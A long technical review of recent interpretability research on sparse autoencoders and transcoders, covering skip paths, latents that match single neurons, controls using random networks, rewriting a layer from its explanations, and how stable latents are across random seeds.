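The comparison used the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on a prediction that can be traced back to the prompt through latents alone, with the rest coming from reconstruction errors. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain transcoders at the same sparsity, but generally lower replacement scores, except when very few latents were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders seemed to help somewhat, though less than cross-layer transcoders. For a given reconstruction error, skip transcoders had worse replacement scores on both models.

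Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip path also passes on and amplifies errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction error falls with everything the skip path predicts correctly, but the replacement score only includes what came from earlier latents. The researchers concluded that skip transcoders did not clearly improve on plain ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they built a simplified model from the most active neurons instead of transcoders. Adding a learned skip path lowered the reconstruction error in every model they tried, but didn't bring the simplified model's predictions closer to the original's.

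These findings are compatible with the smaller loss increase on Pythia 160M. Paulo and colleagues probably replaced one MLP at a time, since the loss rose by only about 1%, whereas the later tests involved all the layers together, where errors can build up. The skip path seems useful for imitating a single MLP accurately, but whether it helps trace a computation through a whole model is much less certain.

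### Transcoder latents that resemble neurons

The main finding of Shabalin and Piotrowski's October 2026 paper is that many transcoder latents closely match single MLP neurons. If a latent only copies a neuron, a researcher could study the neuron directly without training a transcoder.

A latent counted as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions had cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output directions, respectively, of any one neuron in the same MLP. Such matches hardly ever happen by chance. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

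Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these latents made up a minority of each dictionary but were active far more often than the others. These are the shares about two-thirds of the way through three models, using the 0.6 threshold:

| Transcoder | Share of latents that match a neuron | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
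| Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoder | 11.7% | 54.8% |

The last row shows that a skip path doesn't prevent the effect, even though it takes over part of the MLP's computation.

Three further results suggest that the matching latents are the most faithful. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the matching latents alone had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's local map, the same as the full transcoder, while the other latents scored about 0.05. The matching latents were also more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second transcoder with another seed. Finally, the encoder directions of the other latents in their TopK transcoders often changed little during training. Their median cosine similarity to their starting directions was 0.48, compared with close to zero for the matching latents.

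Widening the dictionary from about 32,000 to 1 million latents increased the number of stable latents, those with a close match in the second run, only from 9,800 to 22,000. The 22,000 figure is close to 20,480, which is the MLP's 10,240 neurons counted twice, once for each sign.

But the stable latents are not always copies of neurons. One dictionary of 262,000 latents used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own activation threshold, instead of TopK. About 67,000 of its latents reappeared, and only 13,000 matched neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the rest.

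Their arithmetic experiment is also less clear-cut than they suggest. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B to zero reduces the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for that layer, they found 87 latents that write to the same part of the output, and 63 of these closely matched one of the neurons.

| Latents removed | Accuracy at addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
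| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the close matches lowered accuracy by 45 points more than removing the close matches alone. They may act as a backup that matters only when the close matches are gone.

Transcoders seem to have an advantage for specific concepts. For 75.6% of the common word pairs, the best latent in Google's transcoder for Gemma 3 4B was most active on text that contained the pair, compared with almost none for neurons. But the figure was only 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B, and EleutherAI also uses plain TopK. A different training objective, which makes the first part of the dictionary work without the rest, raised the figure to 21.7%.

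The paper also helps explain why neurons scored so low in EleutherAI's earlier tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the passages came from their strongest activations, but clearly worse when the passages came from the whole range, as they do in Delphi's standard test.

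This only partly tests EleutherAI's design. The probing comparison includes the two skip transcoders, and the count of matching latents includes the one for Llama 3.2 1B, but the analysis of local maps covers only JumpReLU transcoders and has no term for a skip path. None of the models tested is a Pythia model. They all have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the input, while Pythia's MLPs use an older design in which each neuron computes only one. Whether Pythia transcoders copy neurons to the same extent is still unknown, but the public dictionaries would make this fairly easy to test.

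Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against transcoders with an expansion factor below 4, apparently meaning fewer than four latents per MLP neuron. EleutherAI's main designs exceed this minimum. The Pythia 160M design has 32,768 latents for the 3,072 neurons in each MLP, or almost 11 per neuron, and the Llama 3.2 1B design has 131,072 latents, or 16 per neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained two SAEs on the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B's layer 22, which bears on the advice to abandon such SAEs. Only 4.8% of the SAEs' 262,144 latents reappeared with another seed, compared with about 7.8% for transcoders of the same size at the same layer, which slightly favours transcoders. On the other hand, only 4.4% of the SAE latents matched a neuron even at a looser threshold of 0.5, and Shabalin and Piotrowski think SAEs on MLP outputs may be a better basis for tracing circuits, though they haven't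 tested this.

### Sharing active latents between layers

Another possible weakness of EleutherAI's recipe is that k is the same at every layer in a training run. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a November 2026 paper from ByteDance and two universities, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues tested sharing one budget of active latents across layers instead. They trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 latents per layer and 360 active latents per token in total. One version always used ten per layer, while the other ranked the latents from all layers together and kept the 360 with the largest expected effect on the output.

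| | Ten latents per layer | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 27.64% | 27.07% |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |
| Share of dead latents | 3.0% | 3.2% |

With a fixed budget, the middle layers were much harder to reconstruct than the first and last ones. With a shared budget, layer 16 got about 14 latents per token and the last layer got fewer than one. Sharing improved reconstruction in 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine.

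The average gain in reconstruction is small. Zhuo and colleagues also found that unexplained variance falls roughly in proportion to k^−0.13, so matching this gain with a fixed budget would take about 17% more active latents. The gain in replacement score is more noticeable, though it was measured on only 100 prompts.

Zhuo and colleagues didn't test EleutherAI's skip transcoders. Their transcoders had no skip path, and they trained no SAEs for comparison and scored no explanations. The gain may also depend on the cross-layer design. The last layers could use so few latents of their own partly because latents in earlier layers also contributed to their outputs, which isn't possible in EleutherAI's per-layer transcoders.

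The underlying problem probably affects EleutherAI's dictionaries, since the accuracy of its skip transcoders for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B varies widely between layers. A user could reduce the problem by training the hardest layers in a separate run with a larger k.

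## Testing explanations with random networks and with a rewritten layer

A latent may have a high explanation score even if it reflects nothing the network learned in training, or if its explanation is too vague to replace it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that SAE latents from networks with random weights often scored about as well as those from trained networks (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). When Paulo and Belrose used explanations to compute part of a layer in Pythia 160M, the model predicted text little better than with that part switched off.

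### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so the scores of a dictionary trained on it show how well a dictionary can do without them. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They adapted their training code from sparsify and their scoring code from delphi, so the results are directly relevant to EleutherAI's tools.

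| Version | Weights | Token vectors at the input | Fuzzing score in large models | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Trained | Similar to trained | Low |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random but fixed | Similar to trained | Low |
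| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights | Random but fixed | Similar to trained | Low |
| Noise control | Trained | New random vector at each occurrence | Near chance | High |

The noise control gives a word a different vector every time it appears, so the network's input does not identify the word. As expected, explanations for the control's latents failed.

The team trained each SAE on the residual stream using 100 million tokens of RedPajama, with an expansion factor of 64 and k = 32. The SAEs covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia 1B and every fourth layer of Pythia 6.9B. The team drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the explanations. They report fuzzing scores as AUROC.

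On Pythia 6.9B, the scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped. The results for detection scores and explained variance were much the same. The quality figure on the card for EleutherAI's DeepSeek transcoders is also based on variance, so it can't show by itself that a dictionary found something the network had learned. Cross-entropy loss doesn't help with this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

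The results held up in several further checks. Training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference for Pythia 70M and 410M. On Pythia 160M, the versions ranked the same at expansion factors from 16 to 128. Even a tiny dictionary for Pythia 1B (expansion factor 2, k = 4) had explanation scores close to those of the others, although it reconstructed activations much less accurately.

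Heap and colleagues may have trained their SAEs on too little text for the largest model, Pythia 6.9B, where the overlap was clearest. An SAE for this model has 262,144 latents at this expansion factor, and wider dictionaries need more training text. They used 100 million tokens, while EleutherAI used about 8 billion for most of its own SAEs. Longer training might have raised the trained network's scores more than those of the random networks.

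### Why random networks have explainable latents

A random network still applies the same function to its input every time. If the token "Fest" always enters as the same vector, traces of that vector remain in the residual stream at every layer, and an SAE can use a latent to represent them. In the simplest case, the network is a single random matrix W. If an input x is a weighted sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then the output is Wx = (WD)z. W changes the directions but not the sparse coefficients z, so an SAE can look for the same sparse structure after the random layer as before it.

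Random networks may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through random two-layer networks, and SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the outputs than the inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a random transformer.

To find out whether latents merely track tokens, they measured token entropy. Let p(t) be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, across the examples that activate it most. The entropy is

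H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

A latent active only on "Fest" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among "growth", "profit", "trade" and "wages" has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random networks. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against fuzzing score for each latent in Pythia 6.9B, which was more informative. In random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its explanation scored. The trained network also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had explanations that scored well.

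Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. A latent active on "run", "Run" and "RUN" would have fairly high entropy even though it tracks a single word. Entropy would also miss the context dependence of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't", because that latent would have zero entropy.

### The gap in small models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between the explanation scores of trained and random networks in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks in Pythia 70M, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

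Dictionary size might explain part of this, but probably not all of it. At an expansion factor of 64, an SAE for Pythia 70M has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, while one for Pythia 6.9B has enough for several latents per token. But the widest SAE for Pythia 160M had 98,304 latents, and widening it that far didn't change how the versions ranked.

EleutherAI's Pythia dictionaries are all for small models, so their scores may be somewhat better evidence of learning than scores for a large model would be. However, Heap and colleagues' results for Pythia 410M still did not distinguish the trained network from the random ones.

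### What the matching scores mean

The scores could match even if the scoring works correctly. If an explanation correctly identifies a latent as active on the word "papers", it should score highly whether or not the network has learned anything. It would then be a mistake to treat the score as evidence of learned computation. Commenters took roughly this view in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a LessWrong thread where the original poster compared the result to the dead salmon study that had cast doubt on much brain-scan research. One commenter noted that the sampled latents from random networks were all single-token latents, the easiest kind to explain. Another blamed the way researchers evaluate SAEs and expected the latents of random networks to look much worse on inspection.

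Bricken and colleagues had already inspected such latents in their one-layer model. Many activated on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others activated on arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them.

However, not all of the explanations that Heap and colleagues published accurately describe simple latents. One latent in a step 0 network has "Fest" as the active token in its top three examples, but its explanation is about parts of proper nouns, surnames and foreign words. Another, with "Stark" in its top examples, has an explanation about people or entities with authority. The explainer saw more than three examples, so weaker activations on other tokens may have made its explanations less accurate. The published samples don't include scores for these latents, so it's hard to tell whether vague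 explanations like these also scored well.

Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include a random network for comparison, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. The first version of their paper, from early 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, has a title about metrics.

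### Tests that do separate trained and random networks

Tests with labelled concepts separate trained and random models more clearly. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the final Pythia 1B model and of its random step 0 version. Detection scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but its SAEs did much better at sparse probing. The random model's SAEs did about as well as the raw activations or worse.

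The trained model's SAEs were also much better at removing a spurious correlation. In this test, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They then remove the latents most related to gender and check whether the classifier can still tell the professions apart on balanced data.

Part of the advantage comes from the language model itself. A classifier using the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the random model's activations contained less usable information. Another test removes the latents for one concept and checks whether other concepts are unaffected. The random model's SAEs scored higher on this test, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that it compares accuracy within one model and may mislead when used across models.

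In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied computation instead of concepts by measuring how strongly each latent before part of a network affects each latent after it. Even with ordinary SAEs, far fewer of these effects were substantial in trained networks than in random ones. Their own SAEs, which are trained to make the effects sparse, widened the difference but had explanation scores close to those of ordinary SAEs. This suggests that explanation scores don't capture a kind of structure that networks acquire in training.

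The problem also appears in GPT-2. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs on a random version of the model could reach high detection scores, although few of the SAEs' latents reappeared with a new seed. Other researchers have added their own controls. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each chosen group of latents with random groups of the same size from the same layers.

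### SAEs with random parts

A dictionary can also be partly random while the language model is fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values. In a milder variant, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above. On Gemma, this variant had a mean explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

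This comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because an explanation score depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and the milder variant trains its encoder freely. A cosine similarity of 0.8 also lets the learned part make up as much as 36% of a direction's squared length. Fixing the encoder is a stricter test of explanation scores, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 with a fixed encoder. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They didn't test transcoders.

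They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, and the results were more encouraging for EleutherAI's choice of TopK. When the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. When some were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, missing most of the rare ones, and the other designs recovered 7–9%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in that setting, so reconstruction accuracy did not reflect the difference in recovery.

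For image models, measures that match latents to human labels seem more reliable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores for matching latents to labelled concepts were much lower for both controls, but another common measure of similarity was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Labels exist for only a small share of the concepts in a language model, so this approach can't replace automatic explanations.

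### Judging latents without explanations

EleutherAI's own work on evaluation has dealt with a different weakness, the dependence on a written explanation. Paulo and Belrose argue that a latent can be interpretable even if nobody can sum it up in a sentence, as long as a person can intuitively tell activating examples from others. Their intruder test measures this ability.

In this test, the researchers marked the active tokens in the four activating passages and random tokens in the intruder. The four activating passages always came from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. People identified the intruder 65% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on only one in seven.

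Across the 56 latents, human accuracy correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69) than with detection scores (0.50). This fits the design of the tests, since fuzzing and the intruder test both show the judge which tokens are marked.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a much cheaper measure, example embedding scoring. A model with only 22 million parameters turns passages into vectors. For a new passage q, the score compares its average similarity to activating and non-activating examples:

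Δ = average similarity of q to activating examples − average similarity of q to the others

For a non-activating q, the two terms swap places. If the latent is interpretable, a passage should be closer to its own group. This measure correlated only 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder test. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model gives too little weight to the marked tokens and too much to the rest of the passage.

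Removing the explanation does not solve the problem with random networks. For a latent that tracks "Fest", the intruder test would show four passages with "Fest" marked and one with some other token marked, so the intruder would be very easy to spot. Random networks with many such latents would probably score well. Researchers could check this without training anything new, because EleutherAI has published SAEs for both the trained SmolLM2 135M and a version with random weights.

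### Replacing a layer with its explanations

If explanations captured everything that matters about a set of latents, a reader could use them to predict the latents' activations, and the model would work almost as before. Paulo and Belrose tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a skip transcoder, with 32,768 latents and k = 32, on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M and generated an explanation for each latent. They then replaced the transcoder's encoder with a language model:

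1. Take a passage from the Pile and mark its last token.
2. Give Llama 3 8B the passage and one latent's explanation, and ask for a number from 0 to 9 for how well the last token fits.
3. Average the ten numbers, weighted by the probability that Llama assigns to each.
4. Repeat this for all 32,768 latents.
5. Rescale the predictions, keep the 32 largest and set the rest to zero.
6. Pass these values through the transcoder's decoder, put the result back into Pythia and measure its loss on the next token.

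With 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million predictions.

The rescaling in step 5 is necessary because Llama predicted high activations far too often. Paulo and Belrose used quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of the predictions for each latent but gives them the distribution of its real activations. If p is a prediction, the rescaled value is

a = F⁻¹(G(p))

where G(p) is the share of predictions for that latent that are no higher than p, and F⁻¹ finds the real activation at the same rank. For a latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens, only the top 0.1% of predictions stay above zero.

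This step depends on very few examples of each latent. With 32 of 32,768 latents active per token, the average latent is active on about 0.1% of tokens, or about ten of the 10,000 passages. The results were much worse in a trial with 1,000 passages, where the average latent would be active only once.

### The loss and its baselines

Pythia's normal loss on these passages was 3.19. Paulo and Belrose compared the altered models with earlier Pythia checkpoints that had a similar loss.

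| Change to Pythia 160M | Share of training data seen by a checkpoint with similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | About 25% |
| Residual stream SAE with its real activations | About 10% |
| Transcoder with all activations predicted from explanations | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | Similar to the row above |
| Predicted activations without rescaling | Barely trained |

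Comparing with checkpoints makes small increases in loss look large. If the transcoder raised the loss by 0.73%, as the skip transcoder for Pythia 160M did in EleutherAI's comparison with SAEs, the increase would be only about 0.02. The percentages based on checkpoints are rough, because Pythia's loss changes slowly late in training and didn't fall steadily on these passages.

The comparison with zero is more informative, because it shows that using the explanations for every latent was hardly better than ignoring them. The result for the residual stream SAE was similar, so the problem isn't specific to transcoders.

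Paulo and Belrose describe this baseline both as setting the MLP's output to zero and as treating every latent as inactive. The two differ in a skip transcoder, because its linear path still produces an output when no latent is active. They also switched the latents off in stages, which suggests that the linear path stayed on. If it did, the explanations added almost nothing to what a single matrix could do.

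Detection scores are still informative. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the latents, the loss rose less if they started with the highest-scoring latents than if they chose at random. Random replacement raised the loss more than switching off the same share of latents. Without rescaling, replacing even 20% of the latents hurt the model's performance.

The rewritten model did beat the zero baseline when Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions using the real activations on the test passages. This rescaling uses information that a reader of the explanations wouldn't have, so it isn't a fair test of them. But the result suggests that some of the damage came from the small sample. Paulo and Belrose expected 100,000 passages to give a better result, but they didn't have enough compute to run that many.

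### What the explanations lack

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame low specificity, the share of inactive latents that the reader correctly predicts to be inactive. The false alarm rate of around 20% corresponds to a specificity of 80%. The table shows what this means with 32,736 inactive latents at each token, assuming that the reader also finds all 32 active ones:

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted latents that are really active |
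|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

Rescaling removes most of the reader's false alarms, but also many of its correct predictions. The model then receives less wrong information, but it loses information from latents that should be active.

Latents with higher detection or fuzzing scores had better specificity, and the reader also found more of their real activations. The scores therefore rank explanations sensibly, but even explanations with good scores are far less precise than this task requires. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so that it has to describe how they differ. Delphi's option to include similar non-activating passages is based on a related idea, but they haven't repeated the rewriting experiment with that option.

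The poor results may be due as much to the model reading the explanations as to the explanations themselves. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and in EleutherAI's later intruder test, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, little better than guessing. A stronger model might make much better predictions from the same explanations. Testing this on only the highest-scoring latents would take less compute than repeating all 327 million predictions.

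## How much the learned features depend on the random seed

Even if a latent has a good explanation, a second training run might not produce it. To measure how often latents recur, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of their latents, and two for Llama 3 8B with 131,072 latents each shared only 30%.

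### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

For the main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Every SAE received the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling the rows of E and the columns of D in the same way changes every latent's number but not what the SAE computes, so comparing latent 5 with latent 5 would be pointless. Paulo and Belrose instead looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. In this invented example, A and B are two SAEs with three latents each, and the numbers are the similarities between their decoder directions:

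| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | **0.95** | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | **0.75** |
| A3 | **0.78** | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A2 and A3 are both closest to B1, but only one of them can be matched with it. Matching A2 with B1 leaves B3 for A3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 2.05. Matching A3 with B1 instead gives 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.78 = 2.48, the highest total of the six possible pairings.

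The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI needed 8 hours and over 300 GB of memory for 131,000 latents. With cubic scaling, the 262,144-latent dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B would take about 64 hours. Taking each latent's nearest neighbour requires much less computation, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods matched nearly identical sets of latents.

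Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They call a latent shared if it has the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder directions in the example give the same pairs, with similarities of 0.90 for A1, 0.60 for A2 and 0.72 for A3. Then only A1 and A3 are shared.

### How many latents reappear

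The similarities fell into a high cluster and a low cluster. They averaged 0.72 where the encoder and decoder pairings were the same and 0.33 where the pairings differed.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine seeds and 36 pairings. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would have no counterpart after eight comparisons. Some latents must therefore reappear almost every time and others almost never.

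The most frequently active latents tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest tended to have none. But a significant number of unshared latents were active more often than the shared ones.

The 42% figure is uncertain. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI reported 53% for two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer and amount of text. In that post, 35% of latents were unique after three seeds, while the later study needed nine seeds to reach that level. Neither the post nor the paper explains the difference. They may have used different values of k, since EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* release includes dictionaries with k = 32 and k = 128.

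### What changes the overlap

Paulo and Belrose varied the training settings one at a time:

| Change | Shared latents |
|---|---|
| More latents | Fewer |
| Larger k | Fewer |
| Longer training | More |
| ReLU or gated SAE instead of TopK, on GPT-2 | More |
| Early layers or the last layer instead of a middle one | Fewer |

The Llama SAEs were wider than the Pythia ones and trained on a much larger model, so the drop from 42% to 30% can't be attributed to either difference alone.

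Features match much more closely across seeds when the dictionary is very small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3%, or 14 out of 15, between SAEs with only 15 latents. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's Gemma 3 4B transcoders, stable latents made up about 30% of the dictionary at 32,000 latents but only about 2% at 1 million.

Width doesn't always have this effect. Gerasimov and colleagues trained many SAEs with different seeds and counted how often each latent reappeared, comparing only decoder directions and matching each latent to its nearest neighbour. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Doubling the width from 32,768 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 9.6% to 46.8% for layer 7 of Pythia 160M, but lowered it from 10.9% to 4.9%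 for layer 4. Under this looser matching rule, a wider SAE offers more candidates for a match, which may partly offset the effect of width.

EleutherAI first suspected that absorption caused the differences between seeds, because SAEs trained from different seeds might absorb different cases of a general latent and work equally well. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption isn't the main cause, because longer training and a smaller k make it worse but made their SAEs agree more across seeds.

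### Unshared latents with good explanations

Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose used detection to score explanations of latents from two of the Pythia SAEs. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the latents scored above 0.8. Latents that appeared in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well.

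| Similarity | Explanation in first SAE | Score | Explanation in second SAE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.87 | Single characters or short strings inside longer words | 0.56 |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations | 0.85 | Punctuation marks | 0.49 |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | 0.94 | Adverbs of frequency | 0.99 |

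Paulo and Belrose picked the first two pairs for the contrast in scores, so these pairs show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a more systematic difference in GPT-2, where unstable latents more often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Div", and stable ones to phrases or meanings. Among explanations that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified 100 latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone.

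### How much depends on the threshold

The size of the overlap depends heavily on the 0.7 cut-off. EleutherAI chose it because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree. When EleutherAI dropped the cut-off and required only that the two pairings agree, over 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent Pythia SAE were still unshared.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, report results at several cut-offs. They compared SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million:

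| Model and SAE type | Same partner | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 79.9% | 65.9% | 42.5% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 69.4% | 61.6% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 82.5% | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 84.7% | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |

On Qwen3-8B, even the ranking changes. ReLU has more shared latents at 0.7, but BatchTopK has more at 0.5 and 0.3.

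A much lower cut-off would count latents with different meanings as the same. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. A cut-off of 0.6 might be as defensible as 0.7, but 0.3 would be too low.

Similar directions may still have different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether removing a latent has the same effect on the output as removing its match from another seed. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

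### TopK and other activation functions

The accuracy that makes TopK attractive seems to come at the cost of reproducibility. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 16.7% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 14.4% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
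| TopK | 32 | 13.8% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 11.6% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The second and third rows have similar accuracy, and ReLU's features still depend less on the seed, though ReLU needs almost three times as many active latents. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK makes training more sensitive to the seed because a latent's output jumps when the latent enters or leaves the top k.

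Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia 160M, with TopK and BatchTopK agreeing most across seeds. Their TopK SAEs had an average matched similarity of about 0.80. This average includes weak matches and uses only the decoder, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents were shared. Song and colleagues tuned each design for the highest agreement across seeds, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs at similar sparsity. TopK can therefore be fairly reproducible with the right settings, but EleutherAI doesn't appear to have chosen its settings for this purpose.

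### Whether more data restores agreement

More data increases agreement, but probably doesn't restore it completely. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met the 0.7 rule rose from 2% to 17% to 29%, and on Pythia 160M from 2% to 8% to 15%.

Reconstruction needed far less data, so an SAE can reconstruct well before its latents have stabilized. On Gemma, almost none of the latents in the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens met the rule, yet these SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million.

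However, Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same number in both SAEs, such as latent 2782 with latent 2782. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated weights, so the SAEs probably shared a seed. Some of the agreement may come from this common starting point, and SAEs with different seeds might agree less.

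Their paper also proves that, as the amount of data grows, SAEs trained on different amounts will converge on the same features. But the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is the point in dispute.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs for GPT-2 with different seeds, on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising at a slowing rate. EleutherAI usually trains on 8 billion tokens, near the top of this range, so somewhat more text would probably help only a little, at least at the small width tested.

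### Different directions within the same space

Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents in GPT-2 rarely reappeared across seeds, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space with every seed. Unstable latents therefore aren't simply noise. Different seeds can describe the same space with different latents, just as two people can describe the same position on a map using north and east, or northeast and northwest, with neither choice more correct.

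The dependence on the seed also appeared with artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found the plane itself.

Removing the unstable latents did less damage to reconstruction and prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

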